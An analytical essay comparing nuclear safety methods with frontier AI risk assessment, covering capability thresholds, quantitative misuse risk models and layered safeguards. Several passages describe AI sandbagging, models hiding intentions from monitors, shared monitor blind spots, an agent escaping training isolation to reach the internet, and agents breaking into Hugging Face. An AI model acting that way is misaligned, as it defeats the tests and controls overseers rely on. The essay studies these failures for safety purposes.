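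OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. There was no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but the company treated it as High as a precaution and turned on the matching safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

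Like Appendix K, these decisions assume the pessimistic value of an uncertain quantity, which avoids a long argument over an unclear result while the model is already in use. Gekker and colleagues recommend defining a threshold so that experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it when the results arrive. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do that in these cases, and the precautionary rule let them act without agreement.

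Anthropic was pessimistic about only one threshold, however. It applied ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, but it concluded from its tests that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. That conclusion depended on the quality of the tests, as every earlier decision to rule out ASL-3 had. A developer that tests poorly will see little sign of danger and may sincerely conclude that it can rule a threshold out. In Appendix K, by contrast, the regulator prescribes the pessimistic values, so an owner cannot get a better result by investigating less carefully.

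### Two estimates with ranges

A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is one of the best attempts so far to estimate how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers assigned 153 people either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 percent (5 of 76) of those without.

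Too few people finished for this result alone to be informative. A standard calculation on these counts puts the ratio of the two success rates between about 0.2 and 2.8. The researchers therefore also combined the results of the individual tasks, where successes were more common. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large improvement.

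A stated range shows how the decision depends on the limit. If a regulator set the limit for danger at a doubling of novices' success, the best estimate of 1.4 would be below it and the upper end of the range would be above it. An analyst following the 1988 reactor rule would compare the upper end with the limit, so the models would fail. But OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" help without giving a number, so nobody can make that comparison.

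The trial's interval also does not account for better models or more skilled use. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Someone who spent months learning to question the mid-2025 models, or who borrowed methods from a more skilled user, might get far more out of them than the trial's novices did.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

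In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, measured by how long tasks take people: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider them robust. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher estimates are outside that range. The NRC faced the same problem with heat-transfer formulas. Its 1989 guide advised against using a formula outside the range of its supporting data, and told analysts who did so to add the effect to their stated uncertainty.

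Time horizons also depend on how testers score each attempt. If a model passes a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring software, analysts can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. These choices can produce very different horizons, and a confidence interval calculated under one of them does not account for uncertainty about which choice is right.

### The error that both methods leave out

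Weak elicitation undermines bounds and estimates in the same way. Suppose a model fails all 59 attempts at an attack, so its testers conclude that its success rate is below 5 percent. A month later, somebody outside the company writes better software for directing the model, and the model succeeds 20 percent of the time. The testers' arithmetic was correct for the set-up they used. If they had made 300 attempts and all had failed, they would have claimed a rate below 1 percent and been further from the truth, because a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance.

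A reactor analyst can make a similar mistake if a computer model leaves out an important physical effect. But the analyst can compare the model with experiments at several scales, and the NRC insists on this in its 1989 guide. One full-scale test, run while the agency was preparing the 1988 rule, showed more margin than engineers had expected from the small-scale tests. AI developers have no standard experiment that shows how much of a model's ability their testers have missed. Sometimes they find out from an accident, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

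Unlike fuel cladding, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called "sandbagging." *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, could do this when told to, giving worse answers to questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general questions. The experiment did not show that models do this unprompted, but it did show that a normal score on ordinary questions does not prove that a low score on dangerous ones is genuine. If a model underperforms on purpose, its failures are no longer independent random events, and neither the 26 percent in the table nor a confidence interval is a reliable guide to its capability.

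Developers can add a margin for what their tests may have missed, much as Westinghouse makes its computer models deliberately pessimistic. Westinghouse can base the size of its margin on the difference between its model and experiments. Choosing the size is difficult for AI developers because they have little to go on except how much earlier AI models improved after release.

### The cost of standing pessimism

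Experience with reactors shows that permanent pessimism can harm safety, so it isn't automatically the safe choice when nobody can tell how large the missing error is. The NRC concluded in 1989 that Appendix K had diverted its own staff and the industry from real safety problems to analyses with "assumptions known to be nonphysical". Appendix K's excessive caution about one kind of accident also made it harder to reduce the risk of another, because it limited how engineers could arrange the power within the core. With more freedom, they could reduce the radiation reaching the reactor vessel's wall. That radiation makes the steel brittle over time and more likely to crack if cold water suddenly cools it.

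British practitioners describe similar problems. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) calls excessive pessimism "relatively common" in the nuclear industry and lists symptoms such as safety cases that are larger, more complex and more expensive than expected. A reviewer may then struggle to tell which of the dangers in such a safety case are real.

For AI, the most obvious harm is to legitimate users. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also block some from medical researchers, and a company that limits a hacking tool to trusted customers slows down other people who defend computer systems. Gekker and colleagues add that people may stop trusting tests that are too strict, and then ignore a later warning about a real danger.

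Always making pessimistic assumptions also makes the classifications less informative. Once a developer cannot rule out that one model has reached a threshold, it will rarely be able to rule this out for the more capable models that follow. They all receive the same label, whether they barely reach the threshold or far exceed it, until the developer can test for the next threshold. An estimate with a wide range would at least show that a later model is more dangerous.

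The NRC relaxed its pessimistic rules after 14 years of experiments on one kind of accident, and the basic design of reactors hardly changed in that time. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra within a few months, so evidence that would justify relaxing the safeguards on one model may arrive only after customers have moved to the next.

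## Probabilistic risk models for frontier AI

Measuring what an AI model can do is only one part of estimating the harm it may cause. In a probabilistic risk model, analysts also estimate how many people would misuse the AI model, how often they would succeed and what damage they would do, and combine the results. Researchers have published several such models for AI since 2025, mostly about cyberattacks.

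### Drawing the tree around the AI model

Fault tree analysis breaks a system into parts and combines their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this method fails for modern AI. A neural network has no components like pumps or valves with their own failure rates. Further training can change its behavior, and a capable model may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

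Analysts therefore draw the tree around the AI model instead of inside it. They describe the steps that lead to harm in the outside world and ask how AI changes the chance of each one. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors start from a model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could harm society. They estimate likelihood as a product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

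There is too little history to estimate these probabilities precisely, so assessors use broad bands based on powers of ten. If they estimate the three probabilities at 50, 10 and 4 percent, the product is 0.2 percent, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the last probability were really 10 percent, the product would be 0.5 percent, which is in the same band. A fairly large error may therefore leave the band unchanged, but so might a safeguard that halved the risk.

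### From scenario to estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a more detailed, six-step method. They find Wisakanto and colleagues' approach systematic, but think it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their first step is to reduce that number. For cyberattacks, combining the kinds of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. They use past incidents to choose a small set, drop unlikely pairings such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded military targets, and add a few attacks that AI might newly make possible.

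The second step is to break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. The third is to use historical records to estimate what these values would be without AI, which gives the baseline. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

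In the fourth and fifth steps, the researchers choose tests of AI ability relevant to each stage and ask experts how a model with a given score would change the baseline. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Finally, a computer draws random values from these ranges many times, much as it does for an uncertain pipe break, to produce a range of possible harm.

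The analysts must also decide how finely to divide an attack into stages. Smaller stages are easier to match with tests, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But if the analysts split a network break-in into particular techniques, they leave out any technique they did not list. An expert who instead estimates the overall chance that a hacker will get in can allow for every method, including unusual ones.

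*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. A panel of human experts estimated AI's effect on only one of them, ransomware against smaller companies. Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the field at risk. They compare the results with human estimates, but using language models to judge how dangerous language models are is awkward.

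### The expected-harm formula

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reduce these ingredients to one formula:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result without it. This added harm is then multiplied by s, which represents how widely the developer releases the model. The value of s is 1 for public access through an online service, lower for tighter access, and higher for freely downloadable weights.

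Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. An AI model then raises the success rate to 1.5 percent.

Without AI: 1,000 × 0.01 × $2 million = $20 million

With AI: 1,000 × 0.015 × $2 million = $30 million

The model adds $10 million of expected harm a year. If the developer cuts exposure to a fifth by restricting access (s = 0.2), the added harm falls to $2 million, provided the criminals cannot get equal help from a competitor's model. If AI also made the fraud so easy that attempts doubled, the added harm under public access would be $40 million.

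Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies to the formula, since a $10 million increase in expected loss could mean five more frauds every year or a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

The hardest number to find is the chance of success with AI's help. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to derive it from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each exercise as a measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five exercises with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

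They then asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a criminal group that had broken into a large company and needed to create working malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve. They made their estimates individually, discussed them, and then revised them.

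The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The second range was wide largely because the two groups into which the researchers had divided the experts disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a great deal from such a model. The other thought that solving tidy exercises is weak evidence of what a model can do in real attacks, where many messy problems interact.

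On the fourth exercise, the first group's final estimates were between 55 and 60 percent, while the second group's were all 33 percent. One member of the first group had started at 40 percent and moved to 55 after the discussion, so the result depended partly on who was in each group. The sample was also small, with only seven people answering every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, and the experts had 15 minutes for each exercise.

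The two groups agreed about what the hypothetical model could do but disagreed about what that meant for crime, so a more precise hacking test would not have resolved the disagreement. The researchers recommend measuring the stages of an attack more directly, for example by timing or scoring people who work with and without AI.

By July 2026 the top score on Cybench was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the test because it no longer distinguished between the strongest models. Those models had reached the end of the scale used in the pilot, where its experts disagreed most.

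### An illustrative floor for cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that every developer would share. For cyberattacks, they began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They then calculated how much Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to that cost if anyone could use it.

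For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a cost of $4 million per success. They supposed that the model would bring 10 percent more attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten kinds of attack together came to $67.9 billion a year. The table gives the total for each form of release.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year |
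|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compared the $67.9 billion total with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its public level to bring the total below $1 billion. But the law's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the total comes from many small crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and treat the comparison as a rough guide.

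Anterola and colleagues also state that most of their inputs are their own assumptions, including every exposure figure in the table. The 60 percent success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using ransomware figures from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they got 8.4 percent. Both figures are estimates of the same quantity, but they differ by a factor of seven, and Anterola and colleagues did not resolve the discrepancy.

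The total also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which would lower it, and any increase in existing attackers' success rate, which would raise it. If AI defenses cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the cheapest attacks, such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If AI raised existing attackers' success rate for ransomware against large companies from 50 to 60 percent, that alone would add $20 billion.

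The total is also a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, because the cheapest attacks account for $49.65 billion of it. Under the same assumptions, a publicly available model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, roughly fifty times the $1 billion reference figure. Using that figure as a strict limit would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models too. Either the limit is far too low for this kind of harm or the assumptions are far too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

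The floor that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these sums. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at least once in an agreed number of attempts, at a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview completed it more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

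This floor is a capability threshold, which a regulator could apply without calculating any probability of harm. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would stay below the floor in about 60 percent of ten-attempt tests.

### Why biology has no floor yet

Anterola and colleagues could not set a lower bound for biological weapons. Cyber analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and records of software flaws. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has observed how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill, so experts can estimate these numbers but have no record to check them against.

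The available tests also cover the wrong parts of the problem. An attacker would have to succeed at several stages, some requiring knowledge and others materials and practical skill. Leading models already score near the top of some knowledge tests, but few tests cover the practical stages. Because the stages' probabilities multiply, raising one from 50 percent to certainty can at most double the overall chance of success, which stays very small if the practical stages remain very difficult.

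Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on that reassurance. Laboratory automation may make practical skill less important, and an attacker with several routes through a stage is more likely to get past it than an attacker with only one.

Trials of the whole process give unclear results. In Anthropic's tests, people who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just short of the company's warning threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged its next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful, but gave no confidence intervals, so the difference may be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on it. Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe the missing evidence, which is expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at each practical stage.

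For AI that speeds up AI research, they abandoned expected harm because nobody can trace the path from faster progress to a particular disaster. Their proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured by a combined index of test scores. They calculated that Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.7 times the trend.

### The sabotage that nuclear goals left out

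The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because of a similar lack of evidence. In 2021 Smith and colleagues still cited the exclusion as a sign of how security differs from other nuclear hazards, while looking for ways to extend risk analysis to security.

One method they discuss, RIMES, ranks possible attacks by difficulty and potential damage. An analyst can judge difficulty by studying a plant's defences, without guessing how many people want to attack it. The NRC's design basis threat also avoids that guess by specifying the attacker in advance.

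Most AI misuse scenarios are deliberate acts, which the NRC left out of its safety goals and AI risk modellers are trying to quantify. The precedent for leaving them out is weakest for ordinary cybercrime, which is common enough to give estimates of the number of attempts some foundation. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. A biological attack meant to kill thousands is much closer to reactor sabotage. For such an attack, analysts could follow RIMES and estimate how much easier AI makes each stage, without estimating how many people would try.

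### What the models leave out

As in a reactor study, a path to harm that nobody lists adds nothing to the estimated risk, and the list is harder to complete for a general-purpose AI model. Murray and colleagues exclude gradual, society-wide harms such as job losses. They hope to cover loss of control, but those scenarios have no AI-free baseline for comparison.

All ten kinds of attack in Anterola and colleagues' calculation begin with a human attacker. Their near-zero figure for use inside the company accounts for dishonest staff and stolen models, but not for a model that attacks someone by itself. Their paper is dated July 20, 2026, a week after AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

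Wisakanto and colleagues recommend including a generous allowance for unforeseen dangers in the risk estimate. As with Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" accidents, nobody can tell how large that allowance needs to be.

Unlike failing pumps, attackers also adapt to defences. If a company blocks one way into its network, a criminal can try another, so the chance of success at one stage depends on what happened at the others. Touzet and colleagues criticise published AI risk estimates for neglecting such dependencies.

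*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling these threats with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. When new evidence arrives about one event, such as a rise in phishing emails, the analyst can recalculate the probabilities of the others. The results don't account for events or links that were left out of the diagram.

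The number of attempts can change just as fast. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month in early 2025 and demand money. By November of that year, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in its hacking. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would increase the number of attempts by 2 to 20 percent, depending on the kind of attack. They acknowledge that the increase could be much larger once software can launch attacks without human input.

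Developers also replace models faster than anyone can observe their effects. In the invented example, AI raises the number of successful frauds from 10 to 15 a year. Even if AI had no effect, chance would produce 15 or more in about 8 percent of years, so a full year of records could not reliably show the difference. By then most users would have moved to a newer model. Analysts could combine records from several models, but the result would average over systems with different abilities.

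Murray and colleagues argue that one advantage of quantitative estimates is that they can be checked against events. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and losses stay flat, analysts know they have to revise it. A rise from 10 successful frauds a year to 100 would be noticeable within a few months, provided the victims reported them, but a rise to 15 might never be detected, though it would also matter to the victims.

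## Layers of protection and the failures they share

Deterministic and probabilistic safety analyses can both be wrong, so engineers put several protections between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Harm then requires all of them to fail. This approach, called defence in depth, works only to the extent that the protections fail independently. AI developers now describe their safeguards in the same terms.

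### Five levels

The IAEA's 1996 report on defence in depth, INSAG-10, starts with the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in. A water-cooled reactor has four: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment building. Barriers can break, so a plant also needs equipment and procedures to protect them. INSAG-10 sorts these into five levels.

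| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal running | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Automatic controls, instruments, inspections |
| 3 | Control the accidents in the design basis | Emergency cooling and other safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit releases | Extra equipment, improvised measures, protection of the containment |
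| 5 | Reduce harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level takes over if the one before it fails. If a well-made cooling pump stops anyway, automatic controls reduce the reactor's power. If cooling keeps getting worse, emergency pumps start. If they fail too, operators use whatever still works, including any source of fresh water they can connect. If radioactive material still gets out, the authorities tell people to shelter or leave.

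The IAEA gives priority to prevention because a plant generally performs worse, and less predictably, outside normal operation. Good emergency measures at Level 4 do not excuse poor design at the earlier levels. An owner also cannot justify running a plant without one of its protections by pointing to the others.

### What independence requires

The aim is that a failure at one level, or even failures at several, will not disable the rest. But a fire can both start an accident and destroy the equipment meant to deal with it. Much of this happened at Browns Ferry in 1975, when a candle set fire to cables. Engineers therefore put duplicate pumps and cables in separate places, with walls or fire zones between them.

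A second identical pump protects only against faults that affect one pump at a time. Placing the pumps far apart does not help if both have the same design flaw, or if one technician makes the same mistake on both. For these cases the IAEA recommends diversity, which means doing the same job with different kinds of equipment.

People can also defeat several protections at once. The IAEA is particularly concerned about wrong actions, as opposed to forgotten steps, because a wrong action can easily lead to common-cause failures and analysts cannot foresee every such action. It cites Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples.

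In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms, but the accident disabled three. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

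Levels of protection cannot always be fully independent. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly broke apart, engineers could not rely on a separate level to cope, so they take extra precautions in choosing the steel, inspecting the vessel and adding margin. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) calls for independence between levels "to the extent reasonably practicable", above all between Levels 3 and 4.

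### Layers as insurance against the calculation

In INSAG-10, the IAEA states that dropping a nuclear plant's evacuation plan would be inconsistent with defence in depth, however effective the earlier levels of protection seem. This applies even if analysts calculate that the core would be damaged only once in a million years, a result that might lead the owner to question the need for the plan or for a strong containment building.

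Nuclear plants need several layers of protection mainly because the calculated risk may be wrong. INSAG-10 lists factors that are hard to quantify, including common causes, software faults, some human errors and how a company runs its plant, so it relies on deterministic design to limit their effects. It also judged that figures much smaller than 1 in 100,000 a year for severe core damage would be difficult to validate, and concluded that future plants needed better containment as well as better prevention.

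A layer of protection still reduces risk even if the estimate for the layer before it is badly wrong. If the true frequency of core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in a million, a containment that fails in 1 out of 10 such accidents still cuts the frequency of large releases to 1 in 100,000 a year. This holds only if whatever damaged the core did not also damage the containment.

Layers also make failure rates easier to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that a single protection fails less than once in a million attempts, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Three independent protections that each fail 1 time in 100 would together fail once in a million attempts, and about 300 trials without a failure could support the rate for each one. INSAG-10 makes a similar argument that when a reactor has several independent levels of protection, each part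 needs only moderate reliability, and operating experience can reveal its failure rate.

### How much a small overlap costs

PRA shows how much the estimated accident frequency depends on whether failures are independent. The hypothetical reactor from the event tree example loses its normal cooling once in 1,000 years and has two emergency cooling trains that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both trains fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core is damaged once in 10 million years.

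Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flaw in the design of the pumps. The shared cause strikes 1 time in 1,000, and each train fails for its own reasons 9 times in 1,000:

Both fail: 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

Core damage: 0.001 × 0.0011 ≈ 1.1 in a million a year

Core damage is now about eleven times more frequent, although each train is as reliable as before. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third identical train would reduce the risk by only about 7 percent. Even if only 1 in 100 failures had a shared cause, both trains would fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

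The single-failure criterion catches a shared power supply, but it misses design flaws and repeated maintenance mistakes because they are not broken parts. The plant therefore passes whether those causes account for none of the failures or half of them.

Engineers have difficulty estimating the missing number with PRA. If workers tested both trains once a week, they would expect to see the shared failure about once in 19 years, and the tests would never reveal a cause that appears only in a real accident. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with control rods. Engineers can learn from the calculation that independence matters enormously, but not whether they have it, which is a good reason to keep the deterministic rules on separation and diversity.

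### Three safeguards on an AI model

Suppose a company trains its AI model to refuse harmful requests, adds a filter that checks the model's answers, and has a monitor that stops suspicious activity. If each safeguard misses 10 percent of harmful attempts and the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 attempt in 1,000, gets past all three.

If a weakness common to all three accounts for half of each one's misses, the result is very different:

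0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.05

About 5 attempts in 100 now get through, fifty times as many. The table compares ways of improving on this.

| Safeguards in place | Attempts that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three that share half their misses | 50 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 50 |
| The same three, with each one's separate misses halved | 50 |
| Two of them, plus an unrelated one that misses 10% | 5 |
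| Two of them, plus an unrelated one that misses 30% | 16 |

When safeguards can fail for the same reason, adding a mediocre one of a different kind protects more than adding a good one of the same kind. A company that improves its safeguards one at a time, and measures each on its own, could spend a great deal without improving their combined protection.

Unlike reactor owners, AI developers can test their layers together thousands of times. They can send 1,000 harmful requests and record what every safeguard does with each. About 1 request should get past all three if the misses are independent, and about 50 if half are shared. The 91.5 percent refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra describes one layer. To judge the whole system, a reader would also need to know how the other layers handled the requests Astra did not refuse.

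The result of such a test depends on which requests the testers choose. Determined attackers look for requests that get past every layer, so such requests may make up a larger share of their attempts than of the testers' set.

### OpenAI's four layers

In December 2025 OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* described a "layered safety stack" that combined access controls, restrictions on outgoing connections, monitoring and training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave a fuller account on November 18, 2026, after a break-in by its own models that July had led it to strengthen its requirements. It now counts four layers:

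- alignment, meaning training the model to behave as its developers intend
- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks a model can reach
- blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or action is dangerous and stop it
- monitoring and response, which detect unusual behaviour so that people can investigate and step in

If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. Reliance on each layer changes as a model moves towards public release, as described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

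| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training, and they may take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. To isolate them, OpenAI limits what each model may do, uses virtual machines to separate the model's work from the underlying computers, and places a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet.

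Internal use greatly changes the risk because the model can reach the internet and OpenAI's messages and source code, so isolation protects much less. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with users who want to cause harm, and its staff look for patterns across many accounts that a check on a single request would miss.

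On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got limited access to the internet despite its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

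One layer detected that another had failed, as defence in depth is meant to ensure. But detection prevents harm only if it leads to action. OpenAI has set up a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its systems now halt work automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. INSAG-10 recommends automation at the start of an accident for the same reason, to make a nuclear plant less vulnerable to human failure. OpenAI's control also stops the output if the control itself fails, much as control rods drop into a pressurised-water reactor when their magnets lose power.

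### Causes that AI safeguards could share

OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on how well its models are aligned. The company says a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would weaken the alignment and monitoring layers at once. OpenAI's tests of how easily it can monitor a model address this dependence directly, but as with other tests, the model may behave differently than it does in use.

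Monitors may also share blind spots with the models they watch. If a company builds both from similar data by similar methods, both may miss the same harmful action, just as two pumps from one factory may share a flaw. This is an inference from how such systems are built, and testing the two together would be needed to measure the effect. Using another company's model as the monitor would add diversity but could expose sensitive research to a competitor.

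As models become more capable, they strain every layer of protection at once, whereas installing new fuel in a reactor does not weaken all its pumps. A more capable model is better at finding gaps in its isolation, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

Some work also requires developers to reduce safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models in the July tests ran with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. Nuclear reactors pose a similar problem when they are shut down for maintenance, because some safety systems are then out of service. Engineers long paid less attention to this state than to full-power operation, but risk studies later found that the danger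 of core damage was of the same order in both. Following that lesson, a developer would plan the protections for testing separately and strengthen isolation and monitoring whenever it turned refusals off.

The layers also share an organisation, in which the same managers, under the same deadline, decide how much time each layer gets. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that it believes its September pause hurt it competitively. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued the company, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court had ruled on the allegation when the report appeared, but if true, it would matter for all four layers.

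INSAG-10 treats safety culture, quality assurance and suitable caution as conditions for every level of defence to work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published a report on common safeguards and their known limitations that leaves out safety culture, risk governance and organisational security. That scope is reasonable for a technical report, but a reader who took its list as the whole defence would miss the causes most likely to affect all the layers.

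Outside reviewers can reduce this problem. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The four reviewers' different methods add diversity, but OpenAI still decides what to do about their findings. In INSAG-10, the IAEA counts independent review by a regulator as a contribution to defence in depth, and a nuclear regulator, unlike these reviewers, can refuse a licence.

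### How far the nuclear levels carry over

Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made an early case for layered defence in frontier AI. They argued that AI resembles other fields that use layered defence, since failures are damaging, the systems are complex and nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. But they took their detailed methods mainly from cybersecurity, which they considered especially useful to AI developers. They proposed organising safeguards by function, by stage of development, or by the methods attackers use.

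Ee and colleagues applied these methods to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found that the commitments could go further on governance, on pre-release reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and on monitoring and incident response after release. OpenAI's 2026 account includes such reviews and monitoring, and its three stages follow the development approach. Ee and colleagues warned that this approach can miss issues that cut across all the stages. Common causes of failure that come from the organisation are issues of this kind.

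The five nuclear levels have rough counterparts in AI. Alignment training resembles Level 1 because it is meant to prevent abnormal behaviour. Monitoring resembles Level 2, isolation and blocking resemble the safety systems at Level 3, and an emergency stop or a pause in training resembles Level 4. Reactor engineers put prevention first because they can build it from proven technology, whereas OpenAI relies least on alignment during research because it trusts alignment least. A nuclear reviewer would object, under the rule that later levels cannot excuse a weak design. OpenAI would presumably reply that nobody yet knows how to make the first level strong, which explains the choice but leaves the first level weak.

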